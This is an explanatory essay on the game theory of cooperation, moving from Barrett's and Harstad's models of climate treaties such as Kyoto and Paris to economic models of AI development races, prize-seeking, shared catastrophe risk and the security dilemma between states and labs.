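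A less ambitious treaty can be much larger. Suppose each member gives the others' benefits only a tenth of the weight it gives its own. Harstad's formula then allows up to 21 members, each cutting 2 units, the same as each of the three members of the stricter treaty. The total cut rises from 6 units to 42. If the 21 tried to do what was best for the group, each would cut 20 units, and the treaty would collapse. Low ambition can therefore be the better choice, at least until all the countries that matter have joined. After that, lowering it further only reduces the cuts.

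### What the theory says about Kyoto and Paris

According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental treaties would have either many members who promised little or a few who promised a lot, and climate negotiators have since proved him right "with depressing regularity". The two main climate treaties look rather like these two types.

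The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 legally bound industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average in the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits. Its designers meant it as a first step, with tighter limits and more countries to follow. In Barrett's view, a climate treaty has to attract broad participation and make its members comply while requiring large cuts. He thought Kyoto failed on all three.

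The Kyoto Protocol's penalties for missing a target were weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, on top of whatever its new limit required. But the country had to carry out this penalty itself, and it had two ways to avoid doing so. It could refuse to accept a new limit unless the limit was generous enough to cancel the penalty, or it could miss the next target too and carry the debt forward. Other members could suspend its right to trade emission permits, but this would also hurt some countries that had complied, because suspending a large seller would raise the price for buyers and suspending a large buyer would lower it for sellers. None of these measures was binding, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment to make them so, and by 2008 the members had not adopted one.

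The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and in 2011 it withdrew. Russia had no trouble complying because its limit was its 1990 level, and by 2005 its emissions were almost 29 per cent lower than that. It could sell its spare permits, which critics called "hot air", to other countries, and those countries could then meet their own targets without any real fall in global emissions.

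Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the negotiators should have begun by asking what kind of agreement they could enforce. Instead, they had spent most of their effort on who should cut emissions and by how much. He warned that the treaty might never enter into force, or might not survive if it did. It did enter into force, in 2005.

After talks in Copenhagen in 2009 failed to strengthen the Kyoto Protocol, governments gave up negotiating one another's limits. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country instead decides what to pledge and publishes its pledge. The agreement had the support of 195 states. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, called this a remarkable diplomatic achievement but wondered whether it was possible only because the agreement required so little. He wrote that the agreement is self-enforcing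 because it is voluntary. A country has little to gain by leaving a treaty that lets it choose its own target.

Free riding can continue inside such a treaty. Barrett had already pointed out in his article on Kyoto's negotiators that when every country is a member, free riding means every country does too little. He thought the first Paris pledges could keep warming to 2°C only if a technological breakthrough made emissions plummet from about 2030, and that even then the chance would be no better than 50%. He also doubted that anyone could easily measure the agreement's effect, since nobody can observe what countries would have done without it. Columbia University's State of the Planet quotes him as saying that the full effect of 25 years of climate negotiations was "very close to zero".

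Harstad judges Paris more favorably. In the 1990s a few rich countries produced much of the world's emissions, and some were willing to accept binding limits. By the 2010s there were many more large emitters to attract and fewer countries willing to be bound, so he thinks it made sense to give up strict limits to gain more members. He regards both designs as second best and admits that two treaties provide very little data. The theory fits them well, but so would an explanation based on domestic politics, such as governments avoiding expensive promises whatever other countries do.

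### Objections to the model

The most obvious weakness is that Barrett's treaty game happens once, while states deal with each other year after year. In theory, Nash's strategy for repeated games can sustain cooperation among any number of patient actors. Barrett replies that states can always renegotiate. If one of 100 states cheated, the strategy would require them all to stop abating forever, and each of the innocent ones would lose 97.5 a round. They would do better to forgive the cheat and start again, and because the cheat knows this, the threat does not deter it.

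Barrett then looked for a punishment that states would want to carry out. In the best one, the cheat abates alone for a round, and each of the other states gains 1 from its effort. With three states, forgiving the cheat immediately would give each of the others only 0.5, so they punish it. With four, forgiving it would give each of them 1.5, so they forgive it. The limit is again three states, and Barrett proved that no other punishment can raise it.

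Some later models leave more room for cooperation. In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Sakamoto and Karp found that patient countries can reach an effective agreement after a series of short-lived, ineffective ones, even without sanctions or long-term commitments. The countries must believe that cooperation is possible but hard, presumably because a government that expected another good deal soon would risk little by wrecking this one.

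Foresight can also make treaties of more than three countries stable. In Harstad's model with variable cuts, a treaty of four would soon shrink to three. A country thinking of leaving a treaty of five should therefore expect to end up outside a treaty of three, which is worth 6 to it, while staying is worth 8. So five is stable, and by similar reasoning so is eight. This assumes that countries which leave never come back, and that governments trust a fairly long chain of predictions about one another.

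Barrett admits that real states are not identical. Olson's argument suggests that a large enough country would act alone. In the example above, a state that gained 3 from its own abatement, instead of 1, would abate at a cost of 2.5 whatever the others did. But its abatement would not give the others a reason to sign a treaty. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) studied a model with two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that the difference did not make stable treaties larger.

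Countries that care more could pay the others to join a treaty. Barrett argued in his article on Kyoto's negotiators that such payments do very little by themselves, because somebody then has to make the rich countries pay. He thought this happened with the Montreal Protocol, where the difficulty shifted from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to fund everyone else's cuts. He later qualified this in a 2001 paper, cited by Harstad, which found that a large treaty may be impossible without payments when countries are very unequal.

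Another objection is that the game may be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This might be the case if everyone knew the exact threshold for a catastrophe, though *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes that uncertainty about the threshold can turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Abatement may also cost less than the model suggests, because it brings the cleaner air and lower fuel bills that Ostrom mentioned. In the example, a side benefit of 1.6 would reduce the net cost from 2.5 to 0.9, and every state would abate without a treaty. But a side benefit of only 1 would reduce the net cost to 1.5, shrink the stable treaty from three members to two, and lower the total gain from 292.5 to 197. This result depends on the model's simple assumptions about costs and benefits, and Harstad notes that other assumptions can produce large treaties.

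Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks people have exaggerated the free-rider problem. In Legal Planet's *Our Mental Models of Climate Change*, he pointed out that the places which had led on cutting emissions did not seem to have suffered enough for it to show among the ordinary ups and downs of their economies. Barrett's work suggests an answer. Stabilising the climate eventually requires net emissions of zero, so a country that stops once cleaner air and cheaper fuel no longer cover the cost will still have most of its cuts to make. The early leaders had made only the first cuts, which are usually the cheapest.

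Parson also noted that the strongest opponents of climate action had tried to stop other people's cuts as well as their own. This is harder for the theory to explain, because a free rider should welcome other people's cuts. But a country that depends on selling coal or oil loses customers when others cut their emissions. If that loss is larger than its gain from a cooler climate, the country is in a deadlock and would not want a treaty even if everyone else signed.

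## The view that AI competition is a contest for a prize

In Barrett's models, a state that stays out of a climate treaty saves the cost of cutting its emissions, and that saving is worth the same to it whether or not its neighbours save the money too. AI developers seem to differ, because much of what they want comes from being ahead. The first company to build AI that can do most human work might take most of the market, and the first government to control it might gain a military lead that no rival could close. In the worked example near the start, this advantage was the prize, w, which kept two rivals pressing ahead at a level of harm that would otherwise have stopped them both.

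Researchers who hold this view accept that developers also free ride, since a careless developer endangers everyone and bears only part of the loss. They think the prize is a separate incentive, and often the stronger one. Making each developer pay for the risk it creates would end the free riding, but developers would still have the prize as a reason to compete.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

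An early model of such a race, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

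A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the size of the prize, since it measures how much better it is for a team to win than for a rival to win.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ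 = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the enmity between the two teams halves, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

A larger μ also makes the race safer, because taking risks then does less to make up for a lack of skill. The next table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

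| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Each percentage is the chance of disaster.*

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more about their own or one another's capabilities. If the teams know one another's capabilities, a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, but a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low.

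Basing a policy of secrecy on this result would be unwise. The model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but governments can hardly arrange that. If teams know their own capability, learning each other's can either raise or lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. In a later model, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is usually enough to win. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they learn that they are close.

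### When the prize outweighs the danger

The teams in the Oxford model choose how careful to be but not whether to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can choose whether to race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most work of economic or military importance. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates. The first to develop it gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c.

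A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 16 and a trust dilemma when c is above 16. If the rival has already accelerated, a country still gains 16 by joining in, and it adds nothing to the cost because, as in the earlier case, one actor pressing ahead is enough to cause the whole harm. It therefore joins however large c is.

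Both countries in this model always prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration because, by assumption, they are equally likely to win in either case and acceleration brings no benefit except a better chance of coming first. If both accelerate, each therefore loses c and gains nothing. A country that expected to win, or that wanted the technology sooner, might prefer mutual acceleration.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. The threat of retaliation can then sustain restraint, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and normal development brings large benefits in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds dangers that accumulate over time, which could make cooperation more attractive.

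Companies may race even when they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up when investors usually wait if they are very uncertain. Tan finds that in a winner-takes-all race, the prospect of a shared catastrophe does not affect any racer's decision.

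The contest model would explain why some executives warn that AI could be disastrous while spending billions of dollars on it. They need not be lying about the danger or indifferent to it. The model would also explain why they might ask for regulation, since UChicago News quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that a common limit would relieve the pressure on firms to keep up with rivals. But a firm that exaggerated the danger to keep smaller competitors out would also ask for regulation, so the request alone is weak evidence for the model.

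### Whether more competitors make it worse

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. In the Oxford model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster too, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill, at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one that had to take risks.

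*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its own technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows. If any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The risk depends only on the loosest player, so any stricter player can relax its restrictions to match and become more competitive without adding to the risk. All players therefore end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the player who wants to win most.

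In Polborn's numerical example, the prize is worth only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If a player 10 per cent stronger than a single rival wins about 95 per cent of the time, the chance of catastrophe even in the safest equilibrium is 42 per cent with two players, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten. The danger falls as players are added because a slight improvement raises a player's chance of winning by less when it has many rivals. If the same advantage wins only 57 per cent of the time, the chance of catastrophe with two players falls to 7 per cent.

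The models' results differ because of their assumptions about resources. When firms share a limited pool of resources, adding firms increases the share that goes to speed. Polborn's model has no such limit. In both models, competition is more dangerous than a single developer, so adding a second developer increases the danger, but the effect of adding a third or fourth is much less certain. A government that wanted to make AI safer by merging five companies into two could be making a mistake.

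Competition can encourage companies to prevent some kinds of harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled firms that buy access to an AI model and pay for its everyday failures, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. When these firms compete, they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because avoiding such mistakes lowers a firm's costs and helps it compete with its rivals. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, which would harm careful firms as well as careless ones.

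### How much of the race the prize explains

None of these models estimates how much the prize and free riding each contribute. The economist Li Gan set out to do so in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three AI labs through a takeoff period. This period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

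A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet, and the cumulative hazard is the sum of these monthly rates. At a steady 1 per cent a month, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.12 after a year, which means about an 11 per cent chance that a catastrophe has happened by then. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but it also means spending more months at each level. With Gan's numbers, the extra research lowers the risk more than the extra months raise it, so delay makes the takeoff safer.

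Each lab weighs that reduction against its reasons to hurry. The simplest reason is that it would rather have its money sooner, and Gan discounts later money by 0.25 per cent a month. If all three labs wait together, this is their only reason to hurry, so they should keep waiting as long as another month would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

A lab that waits alone bears the whole delay but lowers the cumulative hazard by only a third as much as if all three labs waited. The other two also become safer, without slowing down. The lab will therefore wait only if a month of delay by all three would lower the hazard by at least 0.75 points. Gan calls the part of the danger that a lab's speed imposes on the others the "hazard externality". Here it adds 0.50 points to the required reduction, and it is the same kind of free riding that Barrett's states engage in.

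The lab also gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. This contest part of the incentive adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. The total is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so that a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time instead of a third.

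| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The other figures are Gan's own.*

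A common rule would thus extend 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the total reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 per cent, a drop of 27 points, or 39 per cent of the total. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will respond three times as strongly to any reason for speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the total reduction.

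The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months and the three companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and that the prize is half of what they stand to gain. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 per cent if it is counted second. The average is 44 per cent, which makes the hazard externality the larger part.

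More importantly, Gan chose the value of κ, the strength of the contest, that makes labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, rather than measuring it. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points needed for such a race, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The calculation shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast despite so much danger, but not whether they do race this fast or believe the danger is so great.

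If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough by themselves to push labs past the assumed speed, without a large prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which ought to be more dangerous than the average future, but they are low enough that this possibility matters.

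Gan's common rule also maximises the labs' combined payoff. It leaves out the benefit of better AI to customers, which would favour going faster, and the harm of a catastrophe to everyone else, which would favour going slower. The rule is a benchmark for what the labs would agree to if they could, and a government might want something quite different. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

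### What would slow the labs down

In Gan's model, labs race harder as competitors are added. Two labs devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. Three devote 50 per cent, and four devote 95 per cent, the most the model allows, which raises the chance to 81 per cent. These figures assume that adding labs does not in itself increase the danger if all of them go at the same speed. If each new lab instead brings its own danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

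Open source has the opposite effect, at least in an ideal form where every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about capability. No lab can then get ahead, so there is no contest. Each lab's research also advances all the others and increases the danger they pose, so a lab that speeds up bears the full increase in hazard. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

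Real open-source releases are less complete than the model assumes. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out that published discoveries would reach foreign rivals. That omission seems serious, because someone worried about an international race would object to open source for that reason.

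If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is only 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. UChicago News reports a more encouraging result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab gets anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's labs are exactly on the boundary, so a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others.

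Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord has no penalties and no speed limit, so in the model it does not slow the race, but it could make the race safer by increasing safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The labs would lose part of the benefit by using 75 per cent of their computing power for capability instead of 50. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

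These results depend on each lab choosing one research share and keeping it for the whole takeoff. Unlike firms in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, a lab cannot notice that a rival has slowed down and respond. Gan's finding about voluntary restraint therefore applies to labs that do not watch one another, and the accord might do more if regular meetings helped companies watch one another.

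### The case for winning

Some people accept that AI is a contest and conclude that their side should win it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats this argument as the essence of the case for racing. It also quotes a 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thought the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it and the West would not. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that the United States would lose the race if it nationalised AI development or slowed it down.

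Politicians of both American parties have made similar arguments. The Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, quoted in Lawfare, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind economically, militarily, scientifically and educationally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as part of the American story of a race.

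One argument for racing is that restraint would be good if everyone practised it, but nobody could rely on China to do so. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes the comparison in its title, quotes Aschenbrenner calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Someone who believes this can still be in a multipolar trap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view with a payoff table that gives 4 to a country that races alone, 3 to each if neither races, 2 to each if both race, and 0 to one that holds back alone. Those are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and a country that had them would welcome a common rule it could trust.

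The other claim is that racing is better than even a mutual pause. A country that is ahead may expect to win and fear that a pause would let its rival catch up. It may also want the benefits of AI sooner, such as cures for diseases and faster economic growth. And it may doubt that a pause would make anyone safer, because a pause would also slow safety research. On this view, researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them, and may need to use them in the work as well.

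For a country that believes this, mutual restraint is no improvement and there is no trap. In the earlier worked example, with a gain of 4 and a harm of 8, two equal rivals that both press ahead get −12 each, and both would rather stop. Suppose instead that one is stronger, with four chances in five of taking a prize from the other, and that it otherwise loses the same amount. On average it wins 0.6 times the prize. If the prize is 6, the stronger country's payoff from the race is −8.4, and it would still prefer a common rule. If the prize is 30, its payoff is 6, which is better than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint. Its rival gets −30 and would badly want a treaty, but the stronger country would refuse to sign one.

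Competitors who believe the danger is small will race even without a prize, as in the deadlock of the earlier example. Supporters of racing often seem to believe both that there is a prize and that the danger is small, and it would help the debate if they said which belief their case depends on.

The argument's weak point is that the prize and the harm are connected. A country wins nothing if it loses control of its own AI, so every increase in the chance of disaster also makes the prize worth less. Rivals should also be more frightened the larger the prize a leader claims to be pursuing, and if AGI really would let one state dominate the others, they have a reason to attack before the AGI is ready. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of a race.

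### How large the prize is

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, a losing country could join with others to resist the leader and might catch up later. Losing would then be much less frightening, and there would be less reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe in order to win. They conclude that racing is not in even the likely winner's interest.

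How long a lead lasts is probably the most useful thing to know. A sceptic quoted by the Lowy Institute expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and recalls that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted four years. A lead of a few months matters a great deal if it lets a country do something irreversible in that time, but little otherwise. The same is true of a lead that rivals can steal, and Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

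AI that does AI research could make a small lead grow. If the leader's systems improve themselves faster than rivals can copy them, a three-month lead might grow to the equivalent of several years. It would be evidence for this if the leader pulled steadily further ahead as AI took over more of its research. If the gap stayed the same or shrank instead, the case for a decisive prize would be weaker.

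A state with a large technical lead would still have to turn it into power over other states, and nuclear weapons make that difficult. It would need to find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that no missile could get through. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Before anyone builds superintelligence, experts on submarines and missile defence could tell governments a good deal about whether such attempts would work.

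For companies the question is more ordinary, and researchers could study it now by measuring how many customers a lab gains when it releases a better model several months before its rivals, and how many it keeps after they catch up. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 29 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Abraham and colleagues also mention that a lab might benefit from coming second and learning from the leader's work. It would then have less reason to race, and might prefer to let another lab take the risks.

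Developers and governments act on what they believe about the prize, as they do with the harm. If they overestimate the prize, they may race for something that does not exist, and better evidence could persuade them to stop without a treaty. But the strongest claims about the prize concern a kind of AI that nobody has yet used against a rival state, and a government that worries about losing everything may not want to wait for the evidence.

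## The view that fear of shared catastrophe can end an AI race

Some researchers argue that the power AI could give its owner is a reason to hold back, though supporters of racing see it as a reason to hurry. A technology that could defeat any army would be a disaster for its owner if it got out of control, and rivals might go to war to stop anyone from building it. Competitors who understood this would all prefer that nobody raced, and each would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. The race would then be a trust dilemma, which they could escape without becoming less selfish.

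### The security dilemma

The argument draws on older work about arms races. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states content with the status quo still arm against one another. Part of his answer was the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbors, but the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

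Jervis compared this with a stag hunt. A hunter who says he doubts the others gives them a reason to doubt him. States have a further problem, because leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors to it.

Jervis thinks the strongest driver of the dilemma is what a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead for a while. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. Anyone who believes that coming second in AI means being conquered is in the supporters' position, and will find it very hard to trust a rival.

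A threat does not have to be real to have this effect. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that AI may never let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically, but adversaries who believe it will may take extreme action to prevent it. They therefore suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries.

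### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. An AI that could neutralise a nuclear arsenal would take away a rival's main protection, so the rival would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the AI was finished. A state could race without much risk of attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how far its project had got, or expected to win themselves. Rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so the state would not need to beat them. The project would probably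 not stay secret for long, because it would need enormous data centres. Rivals who expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.

The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A lead that grew slowly would give other states time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if a state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country too. If the United States won the race, for example, it might still lose the liberal democracy it had been trying to protect.

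Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

This seems too optimistic, because the score of 0 for holding back alone is barely worse than the 1 for a mutual race. If a rival's advantage really would be decisive, holding back alone could be terrible. A score of −50 would raise the required confidence from 11 to 86 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is terrible too, and if it scored −40, the figure would fall to 56 per cent. The quality of inspection a treaty needs therefore depends on how much worse domination is than a mutual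 race, and states that fear domination will set a high standard.

In another of their examples, an American government on the verge of superintelligence thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change this decision only if the government became more than 90 per cent sure that China was holding back.

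Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), weaken this argument as well as the case for racing. If nuclear powers stay vulnerable to one another, they have one less reason to fear a war and lose their main reason to race. Losing the race would also be easier to survive, which in Jervis's account makes trust easier. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), describe a stag hunt that does not depend on a decisive advantage. In their view, the United States and China gain from cooperating partly because it prevents mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

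### How much fear is enough

Roussel and colleagues tried to work out how bad a catastrophe must look before a moratorium on superintelligence is in each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that raced builds superintelligence first, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if a state that paused does so, there is none. The result depends on four variables:

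- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, where it does not matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- the cost of catastrophe, C, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. By the paper's formulas, that gain is worth the risk if C is below about 1.6, while a state will pause even against a racing rival if C is above about 8.9. If C is between those figures, a state does whatever it expects the other to do.

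| W | σ | Both can agree to pause if C is above | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

*All figures are for two equally capable states.*

A smaller prize and greater uncertainty both make a pause easier. Roussel and colleagues call the range where both states race "Preemption," the middle range "Trust," and the range where both pause regardless "Safe Harmony." In a fourth possibility, which they call "Subversion," the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

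A threshold of 1.6 is surprisingly low. A government that thought human extinction only twice as bad as victory is good could join a moratorium, provided it believed the 15 per cent figure. Yet Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They have no measurement of C for any government, and *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question. Roussel and colleagues therefore refute the claim that racing is always the best choice for a selfish state, but they do not show that racing is a mistake now.

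### Two firms that can watch each other

Each state in that model chooses once and never learns what the other did. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let competitors watch each other and change speed at any time. They study when profit-maximising firms would pace AI development without a government making them, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

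Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full-speed racing. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. (This g is not the gain from pressing ahead in the opening example.) There is no danger as long as the frontier, meaning the more advanced firm's capability, is no higher than the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends on the frontier, so a firm that is behind adds nothing to it.

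A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, moving exactly as fast as safety, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth but exposes them to the hazard.

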